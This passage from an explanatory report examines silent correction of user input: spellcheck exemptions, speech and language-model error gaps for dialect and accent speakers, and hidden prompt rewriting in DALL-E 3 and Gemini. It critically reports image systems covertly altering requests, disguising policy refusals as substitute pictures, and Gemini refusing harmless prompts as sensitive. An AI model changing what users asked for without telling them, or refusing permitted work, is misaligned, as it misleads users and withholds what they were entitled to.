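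The protection can also disappear when the data moves. PC Gamer's *Excel no longer messes things up for scientists* explains that if a researcher formats the cells as text but saves the file in a type that doesn't keep formatting, the next person to open it gets dates. The 2023 option seems to have the same weakness. It belongs to Excel's settings rather than the gene list, so even if a researcher turns off conversion, a colleague's Excel can still convert the names. One of the new options helps, since Excel can notify users of conversions when they load such a file.

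A developer can exempt certain kinds of terms from correction in advance because they are likely to be right as typed. ServiceNow, which makes workplace software, lists its search engine's exemptions in *ServiceNow's Typo handling* (2026). The search engine tells users when it corrects a term, but it never corrects terms that have only one or two characters, are written entirely in capitals, or contain a digit. For example, it corrects "pinn" to "pin" but leaves "PINN" alone because it may be an abbreviation.

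Such a rule cannot help when two groups type exactly the same thing, as in the example of 1,000 people. It helps with kinds of terms where mistakes are more common. The 7.5% limit also applies to each kind of term, and automatic changes to part numbers and product codes are very probably wrong more often than that. The next table shows what three possible rules would do. The first two are ServiceNow's.

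| Typed | Exempt if it has a digit | Exempt if all capitals | Exempt if it has any capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| zx6e (a motorcycle) | Yes | No | No |
| PINN | No | Yes | Yes |
| WeFiBar (a program) | No | No | Yes |
| Dhruti (a name) | No | No | Yes |
| dhruti | No | No | No |
| Teh (a typo for "The") | No | No | Yes |

The digit rule would have protected the gene names, as well as the motorcycle model that Cucerzan and Brill's system changed to a more popular one. Neither of ServiceNow's rules protects an ordinary name, which has one capital at most. Exempting every capitalized word would protect names in careful writing, but also typos at the start of a sentence. It would not protect names in searches typed in lower case or in scripts without capitals, such as Arabic.

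In dictation, the speech recognizer adds the capitals, not the user, and it often gets them wrong. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates of 3.9–13.6% on English recorded in a quiet room, rising to 8.8–22.8% when mistakes in capitals and punctuation are also counted.

A developer could instead have a program detect names and exempt them, roughly as Microsoft's pattern matching does, but this risks repeating the original problem. *Behind the Mask* (2022) tested programs that find and hide names in documents. The programs missed Asian and Pacific Islander names especially often, even when the names compared were about equally common. They also missed 42% of first names that double as ordinary words, compared with 24% of other names, and did particularly badly on Black people's names of this kind. A corrector is likely to mistake these same names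 for something else, so an exemption based on detection would fail many of the people who need it most.

ServiceNow's engine protects names more through its dictionary than through its rules about capitals and digits. It builds the dictionary from the organization's own records and accepts any term of at least three characters that appears in them even once. The name Dhruti therefore won't be corrected if a single document contains it, and because the dictionary normally refreshes every 24 hours, a new employee's name should be accepted within about a day. Applied to the surname example, the test is whether the name exists in this company, however rare it is in the world. Nobody has to request anything, but a misspelling in one record also becomes a valid word. An administrator can manually add exclusions for terms that the records don't contain.

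Web search engines and phone keyboards can't treat every string that has ever appeared as correct, but they can avoid ruling out words outside their vocabulary. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* describes a decoder that gives such words a probability when they are typed, so an unfamiliar name can compete with similar words in the vocabulary. The paper also notes that users are more annoyed when the keyboard "auto-corrupts" a word they typed correctly than when it misses a typo. That is a reason to favour the typed word for all users, which helps people with unusual names without their having to do anything.

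Speech is harder because there is no typed word to fall back on. If a recognizer has never learned a name, it transcribes something else, and only the audio preserves what the user said. *Retrieval Augmented Correction of Named Entity Speech Recognition Errors* (Pusateri, Walia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Apple that looks up similar names in an index and passes them to a language model along with the recognizer's text. This cut word errors by 33–39% on artificial requests for rare music. *RECOVER* (Kumar and Sachdeva, 2026) added fixed checks and a second model that judges each proposed change, and reduced errors in names and specialist terms by up to 49%. In both systems, the developer decides which names go into the index. If a singer's or customer's name is missing, these systems don't help and may even replace it with a name that is listed.

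## Dialects, accents and non-standard spelling

Speech recognizers and language models can misinterpret a dialect's ordinary words and grammar, much as they misinterpret unusual names, because most of them learn mainly from a language's standard variety. A dialect form may be exactly what the speaker meant or a mistaken standard form, and a model trained this way assigns a higher prior probability to the mistake.

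African American English, which more than 30 million people speak, is the dialect researchers have tested most. Its speakers can say "she happy" where standard American English has "she's happy". They drop "is" and "are" only where standard English allows a contraction, and they keep "was" and "were", so the omission follows a rule. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) measured how unpredictable such phrases are for GPT-2, an early language model. It used perplexity, which is roughly the number of reasonable continuations of a phrase according to the model. The perplexity was 67 for "he's a pastor" and 305 for "he a pastor".

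Typing errors vary, so someone who types "aiprt" today will probably type "airport" tomorrow. But a dialect speaker uses the same forms every day, and so do their family and neighbours. A model that misreads one of these forms makes the same mistake with the whole group, and a speaker who repeats the request in the same way will probably get the same result.

### Speech recognition

Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on nearly 20 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate (the number of words replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number spoken) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems did worse with Black speakers. The error rate was above 50% in 23% of the Black speakers' clips and 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

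Error rates rose with the number of dialect features people used. The median was 38% in Princeville, North Carolina, where Black speakers used the most, and 20% in Rochester, New York, where they used the fewest. White speakers in two parts of California had medians of 18% and 15%. Only 13 of the speakers came from Rochester, so the comparison with Princeville is tentative.

Koenecke and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to pronunciation, because it was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. Grammar matters too. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examined the effects of pronunciation and grammar separately, using 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. When a speaker left out "is" or "are", the word error rate was 9.7 to 13.6 points higher, depending on the recognizer.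 When a speaker shortened the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test", the recognizers were more likely to get that word wrong, but the error rate for the whole utterance rose by about three points at most.

One extra error in an eight-word sentence adds 12.5 points, so a missing "is" has about the same effect as one more wrong word in a short sentence. If the recognizer only adds the "is", the transcript may still be usable. Other errors change the meaning. Mojarad and Tang give the example of a recognizer turning "be comin'", which describes something that happens regularly, into "became".

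Recognizers have improved a great deal since 2020, but the gap remains. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group with every model. The table compares two of those models with the 2020 results and with results from *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which tested four commercial systems in 2022 on only 16 people, four of them Black and four white.

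| Recognizer | Type of speech | White speakers | Black speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five commercial systems (published 2020) | Interviews | 19% | 35% |
| Four commercial systems (tested 2022) | Word lists | 15% | 20% |
| Whisper-large-v3 (published 2026) | Read sentences | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B (published 2026) | Read sentences | 2.8% | 8.5% |

The rows don't show a trend, because reading aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation. The last two rows show that the recognizer with the smallest gap between groups isn't always the most accurate one for the group with more errors. Qwen made three times as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers, while Whisper's gap was small enough to be due to chance, but a Black user would still get a better transcript from Qwen.

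When transcribing speakers with Indian accents, Whisper-large-v3 added 9.6 words for every 100 spoken, compared with 1.5 for a smaller version of the model. Most of the additions were repetitions or small grammatical words, but about 9% changed the meaning. For instance, it turned "perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". A reader who didn't hear the recording is unlikely to notice a silent reinterpretation this fluent.

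In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognizers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, most of which included people who speak English as a second language. The gap between standard and minority accents shrank reliably with newer systems in only two of the eight sets. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points.

Those figures describe the worst case, since Metzger and colleagues compared the standard accent with whichever accent had the highest error rate in each set. But their explanation for the lack of progress is plausible. Developers had tested these systems' English in 61 evaluations, and had considered a range of accents in only 12 of them. A new version can therefore be worse than the last for speakers with a minority accent and still pass all of its developer's tests.

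Voice assistants that answer questions directly also do worse with some accents. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, asked OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live the same questions in different voices. The models answered 6.2% and 5.4% of questions wrongly when the voice had a general American accent, and 11.9% and 10.2% when it had a Mandarin accent. The voices were synthetic, so part of the gap may come from how a speech program imitates an accent.

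These errors affect how people speak as well as the results they get. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition failures made African American users feel "othered". According to Mojarad and Tang's summary of that research, users also changed how they spoke to be understood. This is a problem for systems that learn from successful requests, as Alexa's rewriting program did. If someone must put on a standard accent to play a song, the system records a success but gets no example of how that person normally talks.

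### The same request in two varieties

Dialect grammar and phrasing in written text can make a language model less accurate. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in programming, mathematics, logic and planning. The speakers checked that one another's versions sounded natural, and other people checked that no essential information had changed. The researchers then gave the original and rewritten problems to models that were current in 2024.

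| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.9% | 48.0% |

Every model did worse with the dialect, though Llama 3 8B's drop was the only one small enough that it could be due to chance. GPT-4o's 11.6-point drop is a little misleading as a measure of everyday use, because about four-fifths of it came from the 240 planning problems, where accuracy fell from 78% to 31%. Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced the gap, and o1, which always reasons before answering, had one of the smallest gaps. Models have improved considerably since then, so the gaps may be smaller now.

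Some of the mistakes happened because the model misunderstood what the user wanted. One rewritten prompt for GPT-4o included "you gon' write a python function", followed by the function's name. The model took this as a general statement instead of an instruction to use that name. Unfamiliar text alone doesn't fully explain the errors. Lin and colleagues added typos to the standard versions until those versions were as unpredictable to the models as the dialect versions. The larger models still did better on the versions with typos than on the dialect versions.

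Results vary widely in other studies. In *EnDive* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on one reading test fell by about three points in both African American and Singaporean English. On a mathematics test, GPT-4o-mini scored three points higher in Indian English than in standard English. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports drops of 5 to 16 points on one test and 7 to 20 on another.

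The larger figures are partly due to the method, because they count only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English, so the dialect score could fall but not rise. Even a harmless rewording would probably make a model miss a few of those questions. But studies that generate dialect text automatically may underestimate the problem. When Lin and colleagues used grammatical rules to insert dialect features into standard prompts, accuracy fell less than with the versions people wrote. The rules did not produce ordinary phrases such as "wrap it up", which replaced "encode the answer" in the human versions.

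Researchers have found similar problems outside English. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) reports that how well a speech model handles dialects is related to how well its underlying text model does. Training on dialect data improved the speech models, so developers can reduce the problem.

### Standard English that nobody asked for

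*DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) observes that language models increasingly understand dialects of English but produce only standard English with an American slant. A model can therefore replace a dialect it understands. This matters most when it continues or edits the user's own text, because the result goes out under the user's name.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave each of six open models the beginning of a tweet in African American English and a choice of two endings. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". The preference for standard English was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

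The title is stronger than the evidence. The models chose endings rather than editing text, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would change words a user had already written. Their choices also varied by model and by set of tweets. After a dialect opening, Phi-4 picked the standard ending 60% of the time, while Gemma 3 picked the dialect ending 63% of the time. On a different set of tweets from the same collection, Gemma 3 picked the dialect ending only 43% of the time. Standard endings were more predictable than dialect ones for all six models, even after a dialect opening, but informal spellings would make many dialect endings less predictable anyway.

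The same paper found that dialect could change how a model judged a message. The models labelled each tweet as positive, negative or neutral, once in the original dialect and once in a standard English translation. To limit the effect of translation errors, the researchers looked at tweets whose label stayed the same after translation into standard English and back into dialect. Four of the models still gave 13–21% of these tweets a different label in standard English. The other two did so for over 40%, but they were unreliable in general, often changing their labels between two dialect versions of the same tweet.

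Many users don't want a model to answer in their dialect. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) cites research in which African American users found writing tools alienating both when the tools failed to recognize their dialect and when they tried to imitate it. It also describes a study in which speakers of the dialect rated chatbots less favourably the more dialect features the chatbots used.

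Imitating a user's style can also make replies worse. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ten varieties of English. Native speakers judged the replies to non-standard varieties to be more stereotyped and more condescending than the replies to standard ones. When the researchers asked the models to imitate the user's style, the replies showed less understanding of the message and were especially prone to stereotyping.

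The user's text and the model's replies need different rules. If someone asks for a shorter version of an email, the model should keep their dialect, because they asked only for a change in length. If it thinks the recipient would expect standard English, it can say so and offer a version in standard English as well. In its own replies, the model can use standard English unless the user asks for something else, since this doesn't change anything the user wrote.

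### Translating dialect before processing it

A developer can also leave the main model unchanged and translate dialect into the standard variety first. This is a form of query rewriting, and it is silent if the user never sees the translation. Lin and colleagues tried a simple version by telling models to rephrase each problem in standard English before answering. This generally improved their answers to the dialect problems, but they still did worse than on standard English problems answered without rephrasing. The extra step also made responses longer and therefore more expensive.

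Translation can help more when the next program was trained only on the standard variety. *ViDia2Std* (2026) describes a system that translates Vietnamese dialects into standard Vietnamese. The system substantially improved the accuracy of a sentiment classifier, apparently by replacing regional words that the classifier hadn't been trained on. But about 5% of the sentences were classified correctly before translation and incorrectly after it.

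The paper also examined cases in which machine translation got worse after this step. In 44 of them (17.5%), the system had changed the meaning of the sentence. The researchers attribute the rest to the translation programs and to noise in the evaluation, and take this as evidence that their method is reliable. That is reassuring about most of the failures, but in those 44 cases a user's meaning would have been changed before the main program started.

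An assistant is most likely to change a user's meaning where the user's dialect makes a distinction that the standard variety doesn't. In African American English, "he be working" means that he works regularly. A translator that treats "be" as a mistake for "is" produces "he is working", which suggests that he is working now. The new sentence is fluent and close to the original, so neither a spellchecker nor someone reading quickly will catch the error. An assistant that used the new sentence to work out when he is free could get the answer wrong.

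A translation from dialect into the standard language has to be judged on both how standard it sounds and how well it preserves the meaning. *Dialect Normalization using Large Language Models and Morphological Rules* (2025) had people rate translations of Greek proverbs separately on each. People preferred the version from GPT-4o combined with hand-written rules about 90% of the time, but this doesn't show that the preferred translation is accurate enough to replace what someone wrote.

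The risk is much lower if the program keeps the original alongside the translation. A search engine can look for both. An assistant can use the translation to work out what the user wants, then consult the original for the details. If the translation changes what the assistant is about to do, the assistant can show the user its interpretation before acting.

### Suggestions that change what people write

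Suggested reinterpretation may not avoid these problems, because people don't always know exactly what they want to write before they see a suggestion. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) had 118 people from India and the United States write about topics related to their culture, with and without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, affecting both what they wrote about and how they described it.

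The paper illustrates the concern with someone who starts to name a favourite celebrity and accepts the suggestion "Sylvester Stallone". No single suggestion is an over-correction, since the user can see it, ignore it or delete it. The shift towards Western examples appears only when researchers compare many people's writing with what similar people write without help. A company that counts accepted suggestions would record each of these as a success. If it then trained its next model on the accepted text, that model would probably suggest Western examples even more often.

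The suggestions changed the Indian participants' writing more than the Americans' but saved them less effort. Some Indian participants may have been happy with the result, or may have chosen a Western style because they thought it suited the task, but this is hard to tell from the finished text. Asking people for their answer before showing them a suggestion, then counting how many change it, would be more informative.

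This complicates the earlier finding that people can usefully adopt search terms they hadn't thought of. A suggested search term is a means of finding something, and the user can discard it if the results are poor, but a suggested sentence about someone's favourite food or festival, if accepted, becomes part of the finished text. A writing program can reduce its influence by waiting until the person has written the main idea, or by offering to complete a word instead of a sentence. Suggesting a spelling for a word the person has already chosen leaves much less room for influence.

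### People who gain from automatic correction

The evidence so far favours changing less, but a rule that protects dialect speakers could leave people who need more correction worse off. *LaMPost* (2022), a paper on an AI email-writing tool for adults with dyslexia, cites earlier research that people with dyslexia often make real-word errors, such as "hear" for "here", which most ordinary spellcheckers miss. The research it reviews also indicates that suggestions can help people who have trouble retrieving the word they want.

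A good argument for making such corrections automatically is that writers don't have to choose between suggestions. A writer who isn't sure whether to use "hear" or "here" may not be helped by a program that offers both. Children learning to spell and people writing in a second language can face the same difficulty, and checking every suggestion takes them longer.

The earlier cost model supports part of this argument. If choosing a suggestion takes someone as much effort as 5 clicks instead of 1, the threshold for a disclosed correction falls from 92.5% to about 70%. But a person who finds it hard to choose the right word will probably also find it hard to notice a wrong one. If they notice only 20% of wrong corrections instead of 80%, the threshold rises to 89%. They still benefit from somewhat more automatic correction, but much less than the effort of choosing alone would suggest.

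An experiment with readers provides similar evidence. According to *LaMPost*, showing simpler synonyms beside difficult words gave promising results for people with dyslexia, but they struggled when a program replaced the difficult words automatically. The experiment tested synonyms for readers rather than corrections for writers, but it is still a reason not to assume that people who have difficulty with text always want the program to decide. A program could make one correction, mark it clearly and read the new sentence aloud, so the user could check it without comparing a list of similar spellings.

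Second-language writers present a harder problem because they can type exactly the same words as a dialect speaker. Someone learning English who writes "she happy" has probably forgotten the "is" and would be glad to have it added, but the sentence is already grammatical in African American English. Even a perfect grammar checker could not tell the two writers apart from that sentence alone. A longer message may help, since it could contain other features of the dialect or other mistakes typical of learners.

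A setting would be more reliable than a guess, so the program could ask once whether to correct grammar to standard English, fix only spelling, or leave both alone. It should let people change the answer for each document, because many use a dialect with friends and standard English at work. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when a language model used their dialect, and the setting would give them a similar choice over their own writing. Until someone has answered, the program can underline "she happy" and suggest "she's happy", which a learner can accept with one click and a dialect speaker can turn off permanently.

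## Hidden prompt rewriting in image generators

Most corrections described so far change a few words of a request, but some image generators replace the whole request with a longer one. A language model rewrites the user's prompt in more detail, and the image model receives only the rewritten version.

Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a help page for developers, gives an example from DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2023. The original prompt was "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". The new version had more than 80 words and added a setting sun, the Space Needle, the blue water of Puget Sound and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. The result would probably please a user who had no particular view in mind, but not one who was picturing Seattle on a grey morning.

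Hidden prompt rewriting is like query expansion, except that a search engine can show results for several interpretations on one page, while a picture usually shows one time of day from one viewpoint. If the language model doesn't set these details, the image model will, so a short prompt always leaves some decisions to the system. Rewriting does harm when it changes something the user specified or adds something they would have rejected if they had seen it.

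### Who could see DALL-E 3's prompts

OpenAI disclosed the rewriting in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The card explained that GPT-4, the language model ChatGPT then used, wrote the prompts for DALL-E 3 and filled in "interesting details" when a request was vague. When the programmer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT for a posh pelican watching the Monaco Grand Prix, he got four pictures, each made from a different prompt. Users could read a picture's prompt if they knew to click on the picture, though on a phone they first had to turn the screen sideways.

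Other users discovered the rewriting by accident. In a January 2024 forum post, *Question regarding prompt-text used in Dall-e through ChatGPT*, one user reported asking for Axe, a character in the video game Dota 2. The file name of the saved picture contained the beginning of a different prompt, about "a large, muscular, red-skinned warrior".

Developers who built DALL-E 3 into their own programs received the rewritten prompt in a field called "revised_prompt". In *For Dalle-3 API users. Automatic prompt modification is a deep rabbit hole!*, a developer describes requesting "images of ducks" and learning from this field that DALL-E 3 had used a long description of a serene scene. Users of these programs saw the rewritten prompt only if the developer chose to show it.

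Prompt rewriting was only partly disclosed reinterpretation, because even when people could see the new prompt, they had no simple way to return to their own words. Microsoft, which sold access to DALL-E 3 through its Azure cloud service, did not let developers turn rewriting off. Developers using OpenAI's API could include a request in the prompt to leave it unchanged. In *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, one developer accepted rewriting for safety but objected to the added complexity, because photographers often improve a picture by removing things from it.

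### Current image generators

Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026, and OpenAI has also withdrawn it from developers. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, developers can send a prompt to its newer image models directly or through a language model, which "will automatically revise your prompt for improved performance". In OpenAI's example, a developer asks for a cat "hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The revision makes both animals "cute and friendly" and gives the scarf to the otter, although the request doesn't make clear which animal should have it.

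Developers can still read these revisions. For direct requests, OpenAI lists the "revised_prompt" field only for DALL-E 3. This suggests that the newer image models receive the developer's words unchanged, though OpenAI may instead have stopped reporting the changes.

According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, the tool automatically rewrites prompts that programs send to Google's Imagen models unless the developer turns it off. Google returns the new prompt only if the original was under 30 words long, and doesn't say whether the tool also rewrites longer prompts. If it does, people who write the most detailed prompts can't see how they were changed. On Google's own website for developers, the same tool only suggests a rewrite. The user clicks "Help me write", reads the enhanced prompt, edits it if necessary and then inserts it. Venice, another AI service, rewrites a prompt only if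 the developer asks it to.

A separate rewriting step may become less common. Google Cloud says its newer Nano Banana models reason about a prompt before generating an image. If a model interprets a prompt entirely internally, there may be no rewritten prompt to show, which may also be true of requests to Alexa+. Android Authority's *Image generation with Gemini and Nano Banana may be about to feel* (2026) reports that Gemini, Google's AI assistant, can fill in short prompts from a subscriber's personal data. If the subscriber connects Google Photos, Gemini can also use labelled pictures of them and their family.

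Users can try to prevent unwanted additions through their prompts. For turning a sketch into a realistic picture, OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* recommends including "do not add new elements/text" to avoid "creative reinterpretations". Like quotation marks in a search, this works only for people who foresee the problem. OpenAI says ChatGPT may also ask about details such as the visual style when someone starts from a template for a poster or logo.

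### Copying a picture and designing a logo

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how hidden rewriting affects people's results. They ran two preregistered experiments, which means they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The final sample was 3,750 people, who wrote nearly 37,000 prompts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three image generators:

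- DALL-E 2, an older model that received prompts as written
- DALL-E 3, with a hidden instruction to leave prompts unchanged
- DALL-E 3, with its usual rewriting by GPT-4

Participants did not know that GPT-4 might change their prompts. The hidden instruction greatly reduced rewriting but did not eliminate it, so the experiments may understate the effect of rewriting.

In the first experiment, in December 2023, 1,893 people each tried to copy one of 15 pictures. They had up to 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the generator had no memory of earlier attempts. Anyone whose best picture was in the top fifth earned an $8 bonus on top of the $4 fee. The researchers generated ten pictures from every prompt and scored their average similarity to the target with CLIP, a neural network that represents similar images by similar lists of numbers.

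In the second experiment, in the summer of 2025, 1,857 people designed logos from short briefs. One brief was for a family-owned brewery in Vermont and required a pine tree, hops and barley. No logo could be perfect, so the researchers had a language model compare nearly 21 million pairs and choose the one in each pair that better satisfied the brief. They then gave each logo a strength score based on its wins and losses. In the usual form of this method, the chance that a logo with score a beats one with score b is:

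P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>b − a</sup>)

On both tasks, people using unaltered DALL-E 3 did better than people using DALL-E 2 and wrote prompts that were about 24% longer. Their advantage could have come from the better model or from learning to write prompts that suited it.

To separate the two, Jahani and colleagues replayed the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. Those people had never used DALL-E 3 in the experiment, so any improvement had to come from the model. The remaining gain came from differences in the prompts:

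total gain = (old prompts on DALL-E 3 − old prompts on DALL-E 2) + (new prompts on DALL-E 3 − old prompts on DALL-E 3)

The table shows each gain over DALL-E 2. The two columns use different scales.

| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 without rewriting | 0.0164 | 0.808 |
| Part due to the better model | 0.0084 (51%) | 0.748 (93%) |
| Part due to adapted prompts | 0.0079 (48%) | 0.058 (7%) |
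| DALL-E 3 with hidden rewriting | 0.0069 | 0.834 |

When people were copying a picture, about half of the gain came from changes they made to their prompts. This did not depend on expert skill, since there was no significant difference in the benefit between better and worse performers. Replaying the new prompts on DALL-E 2 brought no benefit, so the changes helped only with a model that could use them.

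Hidden rewriting erased 58% of the gain in the copying task, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. The full gain was only about 0.19 standard deviations, so rewriting lowered it by about 0.11. In the logo task, rewriting raised the gain by 3.2%, but the interval ran from −5.6% to 12.1%, so the true effect could be zero or slightly harmful. By the formula above, a logo of average strength made with rewriting would beat one made without it about 50.7% of the time. The 2025 preprint said that rewriting "modestly improved performance" on logos, but the discussion in the published version more accurately describes the effect as not statistically significant.

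The difference between the tasks makes sense because GPT-4 could not see the picture that a participant was trying to copy, so every detail it added was a guess that could be wrong. Many different pine trees would suit a brewery's logo, so an added detail was less likely to spoil it. People with an exact picture in mind are therefore in a similar position to people with rare intentions in search.

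Users don't normally tell an image generator which kind of task they have, but their behavior can provide clues. Someone who has revised the same prompt eight times probably wants something specific, so a developer could have the system stop adding detail at that point. The logo experiment didn't test whether clients would have liked the results, because a language model judged them.

### Does hidden rewriting stop people from learning?

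People learn to write prompts by changing something and looking at the result. Suppose someone adds "seen from above" and gets another view from the street. They may conclude that the image model doesn't respond well to the phrase, but that follows only if the model received it. A language model may have dropped the phrase while rewriting the prompt. Rewriting also varies from one attempt to the next, as Microsoft notes, so a picture may change for reasons unrelated to the user's edit.

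This is a plausible explanation for the loss in the copying task, but the data are only consistent with it and do not establish it. A simpler explanation is that participants learned just as well and GPT-4 then spoiled good prompts. Jahani and colleagues often found extra details or altered phrasing in the rewritten prompts that did not suit copying the target.

The size of the loss weakly suggests that impaired learning was not the only cause. If hidden rewriting had prevented all adaptation but done no other harm, the gain would have fallen from 0.0164 to 0.0084, the part due to the better model. It fell to 0.0069, though the extra drop of 0.0015 could be due to chance.

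The researchers replayed prompts from the groups with DALL-E 2 and unaltered DALL-E 3, but not from the group with hidden rewriting. Running that group's original prompts on DALL-E 3 without rewriting could show whether rewriting only spoiled the prompts or also interfered with learning. If the pictures were as good as those of the unaltered DALL-E 3 group, people had learned just as much, whereas worse pictures would mean they had learned less.

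The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm came from secrecy either, because no participant saw the rewritten prompts. Adding a fourth group that could read and edit them would help measure this, as Koenemann and Belkin's penetrable version did for search terms. Its members might catch a wrong detail before it reached the picture, and would at least know which words had produced the result.

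### Rewriting for the provider's aims

The rewriting described so far is meant to give users better pictures, though it sometimes fails. OpenAI's system card also describes rewriting that enforces the company's rules. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. For example, it changed "Lebron James as a jockey" to "a professional basketball player as a jockey". A similar rule may explain why the Dota 2 character became an anonymous warrior.

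The earlier cost model can't justify a change like this, because it depends on how likely the system is to be right about what the user meant. The user clearly meant LeBron James and almost certainly didn't want an unnamed player. The change has to be justified by the merits of the rule. OpenAI adopted the rule because it was concerned about misinformation and about making pictures of people without their consent.

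Those are good reasons to refuse some requests, but they don't justify hiding the refusal. A user who asks for LeBron James on a horse and receives a picture of a stranger may think the model is bad at faces and keep trying. If the user knew that the system won't draw real people, they could change the idea or use another tool. The system could instead decline to draw James and offer an unnamed player, which would be a suggested reinterpretation.

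The best argument for secrecy, that explaining the rule helps people get around it, seems weak here. OpenAI was already returning rewritten prompts to developers, and its testers had produced pictures of public figures by describing them without naming them.

OpenAI tested its final safeguards on 500 real prompts that had seemed likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, and the image system blocked another 29.0%. Only 0.7% produced a public figure, and the remaining 36.5% produced some other picture. Many of the prompts did not clearly request a famous person, so not all of these users were denied what they wanted. For those who did want one, this outcome was the hardest to recognize as a refusal.

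### Diversity and the Gemini case

Some rewriting is harder to classify. In an early trial of DALL-E 3, most of the people in the pictures were white, young and female. OpenAI responded by having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions of people when a prompt left these details open. For someone who wants four pictures of veterinarians, a varied set may be more useful than four pictures of similar women. The change may also serve a wider social aim or protect the company from criticism, whether or not the user wants it.

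OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting "may alter the meaning of the prompt" and might not match a user's preferences. One rewrite added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a scene with "tiny potato kings", which served neither the user nor any sensible goal of diversity. OpenAI scored its rewriting methods against its own idea of ideal behaviour, so the scores don't measure whether users wanted the changes. Checking the prompts with a second language model raised the score from 64.0 to 75.3, but OpenAI released the version without this check because it was faster and simpler.

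Google had a much more public failure in February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini users saw pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the system apparently refused to generate pictures of white people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, listed Elon Musk among the critics.

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation. Google had "tuned" Gemini to show a range of people, on the assumption that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want to see only one ethnicity. Two things went wrong:

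- The tuning did not allow for requests where a range was clearly inappropriate, such as those with a particular historical setting.
- The model became more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

Gemini may have added words to users' prompts, as ChatGPT did, but Raghavan does not say so, and "tuning" could also mean training the model to behave differently. Either way, Gemini applied an inference about what users wanted to people who had effectively asked for something else. A request for an image of a Viking raid, for example, can specify what people should look like without mentioning race, because it implies a time and place.

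Google presented the tuning as a service to users, which is reasonable when the prompt asks for a dog walker. Making the same change to a historical scene is an over-correction. Users noticed it because they knew roughly what Vikings looked like, but they could not have noticed a change to the dog walker, because any dog walker is plausible. Public complaints, like overrides, therefore don't reveal the less obvious mistakes.

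Google stopped the system from generating any pictures of people and promised to improve it significantly and test it extensively before restoring the feature. Raghavan added that anyone who asks for a specific type of person, such as "a white veterinarian with a dog", should get exactly that. In the explanation, he did not commit Google to telling users what the system had inferred or to letting them change it.

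### Keeping the two purposes apart

For DALL-E 3 on Azure, Microsoft applied safety and quality instructions in a single prompt-rewriting step. A developer who wanted a plain picture of a duck could not turn off the added scenery without also turning off the safety instructions, and Microsoft did not let developers turn off either.

OpenAI's current direct route to its image models makes it easier for developers to tell a refusal from a misunderstanding. If a prompt breaks the rules, the developer gets an error marked "moderation_blocked", which may include a broad category such as harassment and indicate whether the prompt or the finished picture caused the problem. The person who typed the prompt may not be able to tell the difference, because OpenAI advises most developers to keep messages to users generic and use the details mainly for their own records and for light hints about what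 to change.

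## AI assistants and agents: asking, stating an assumption, or saying nothing

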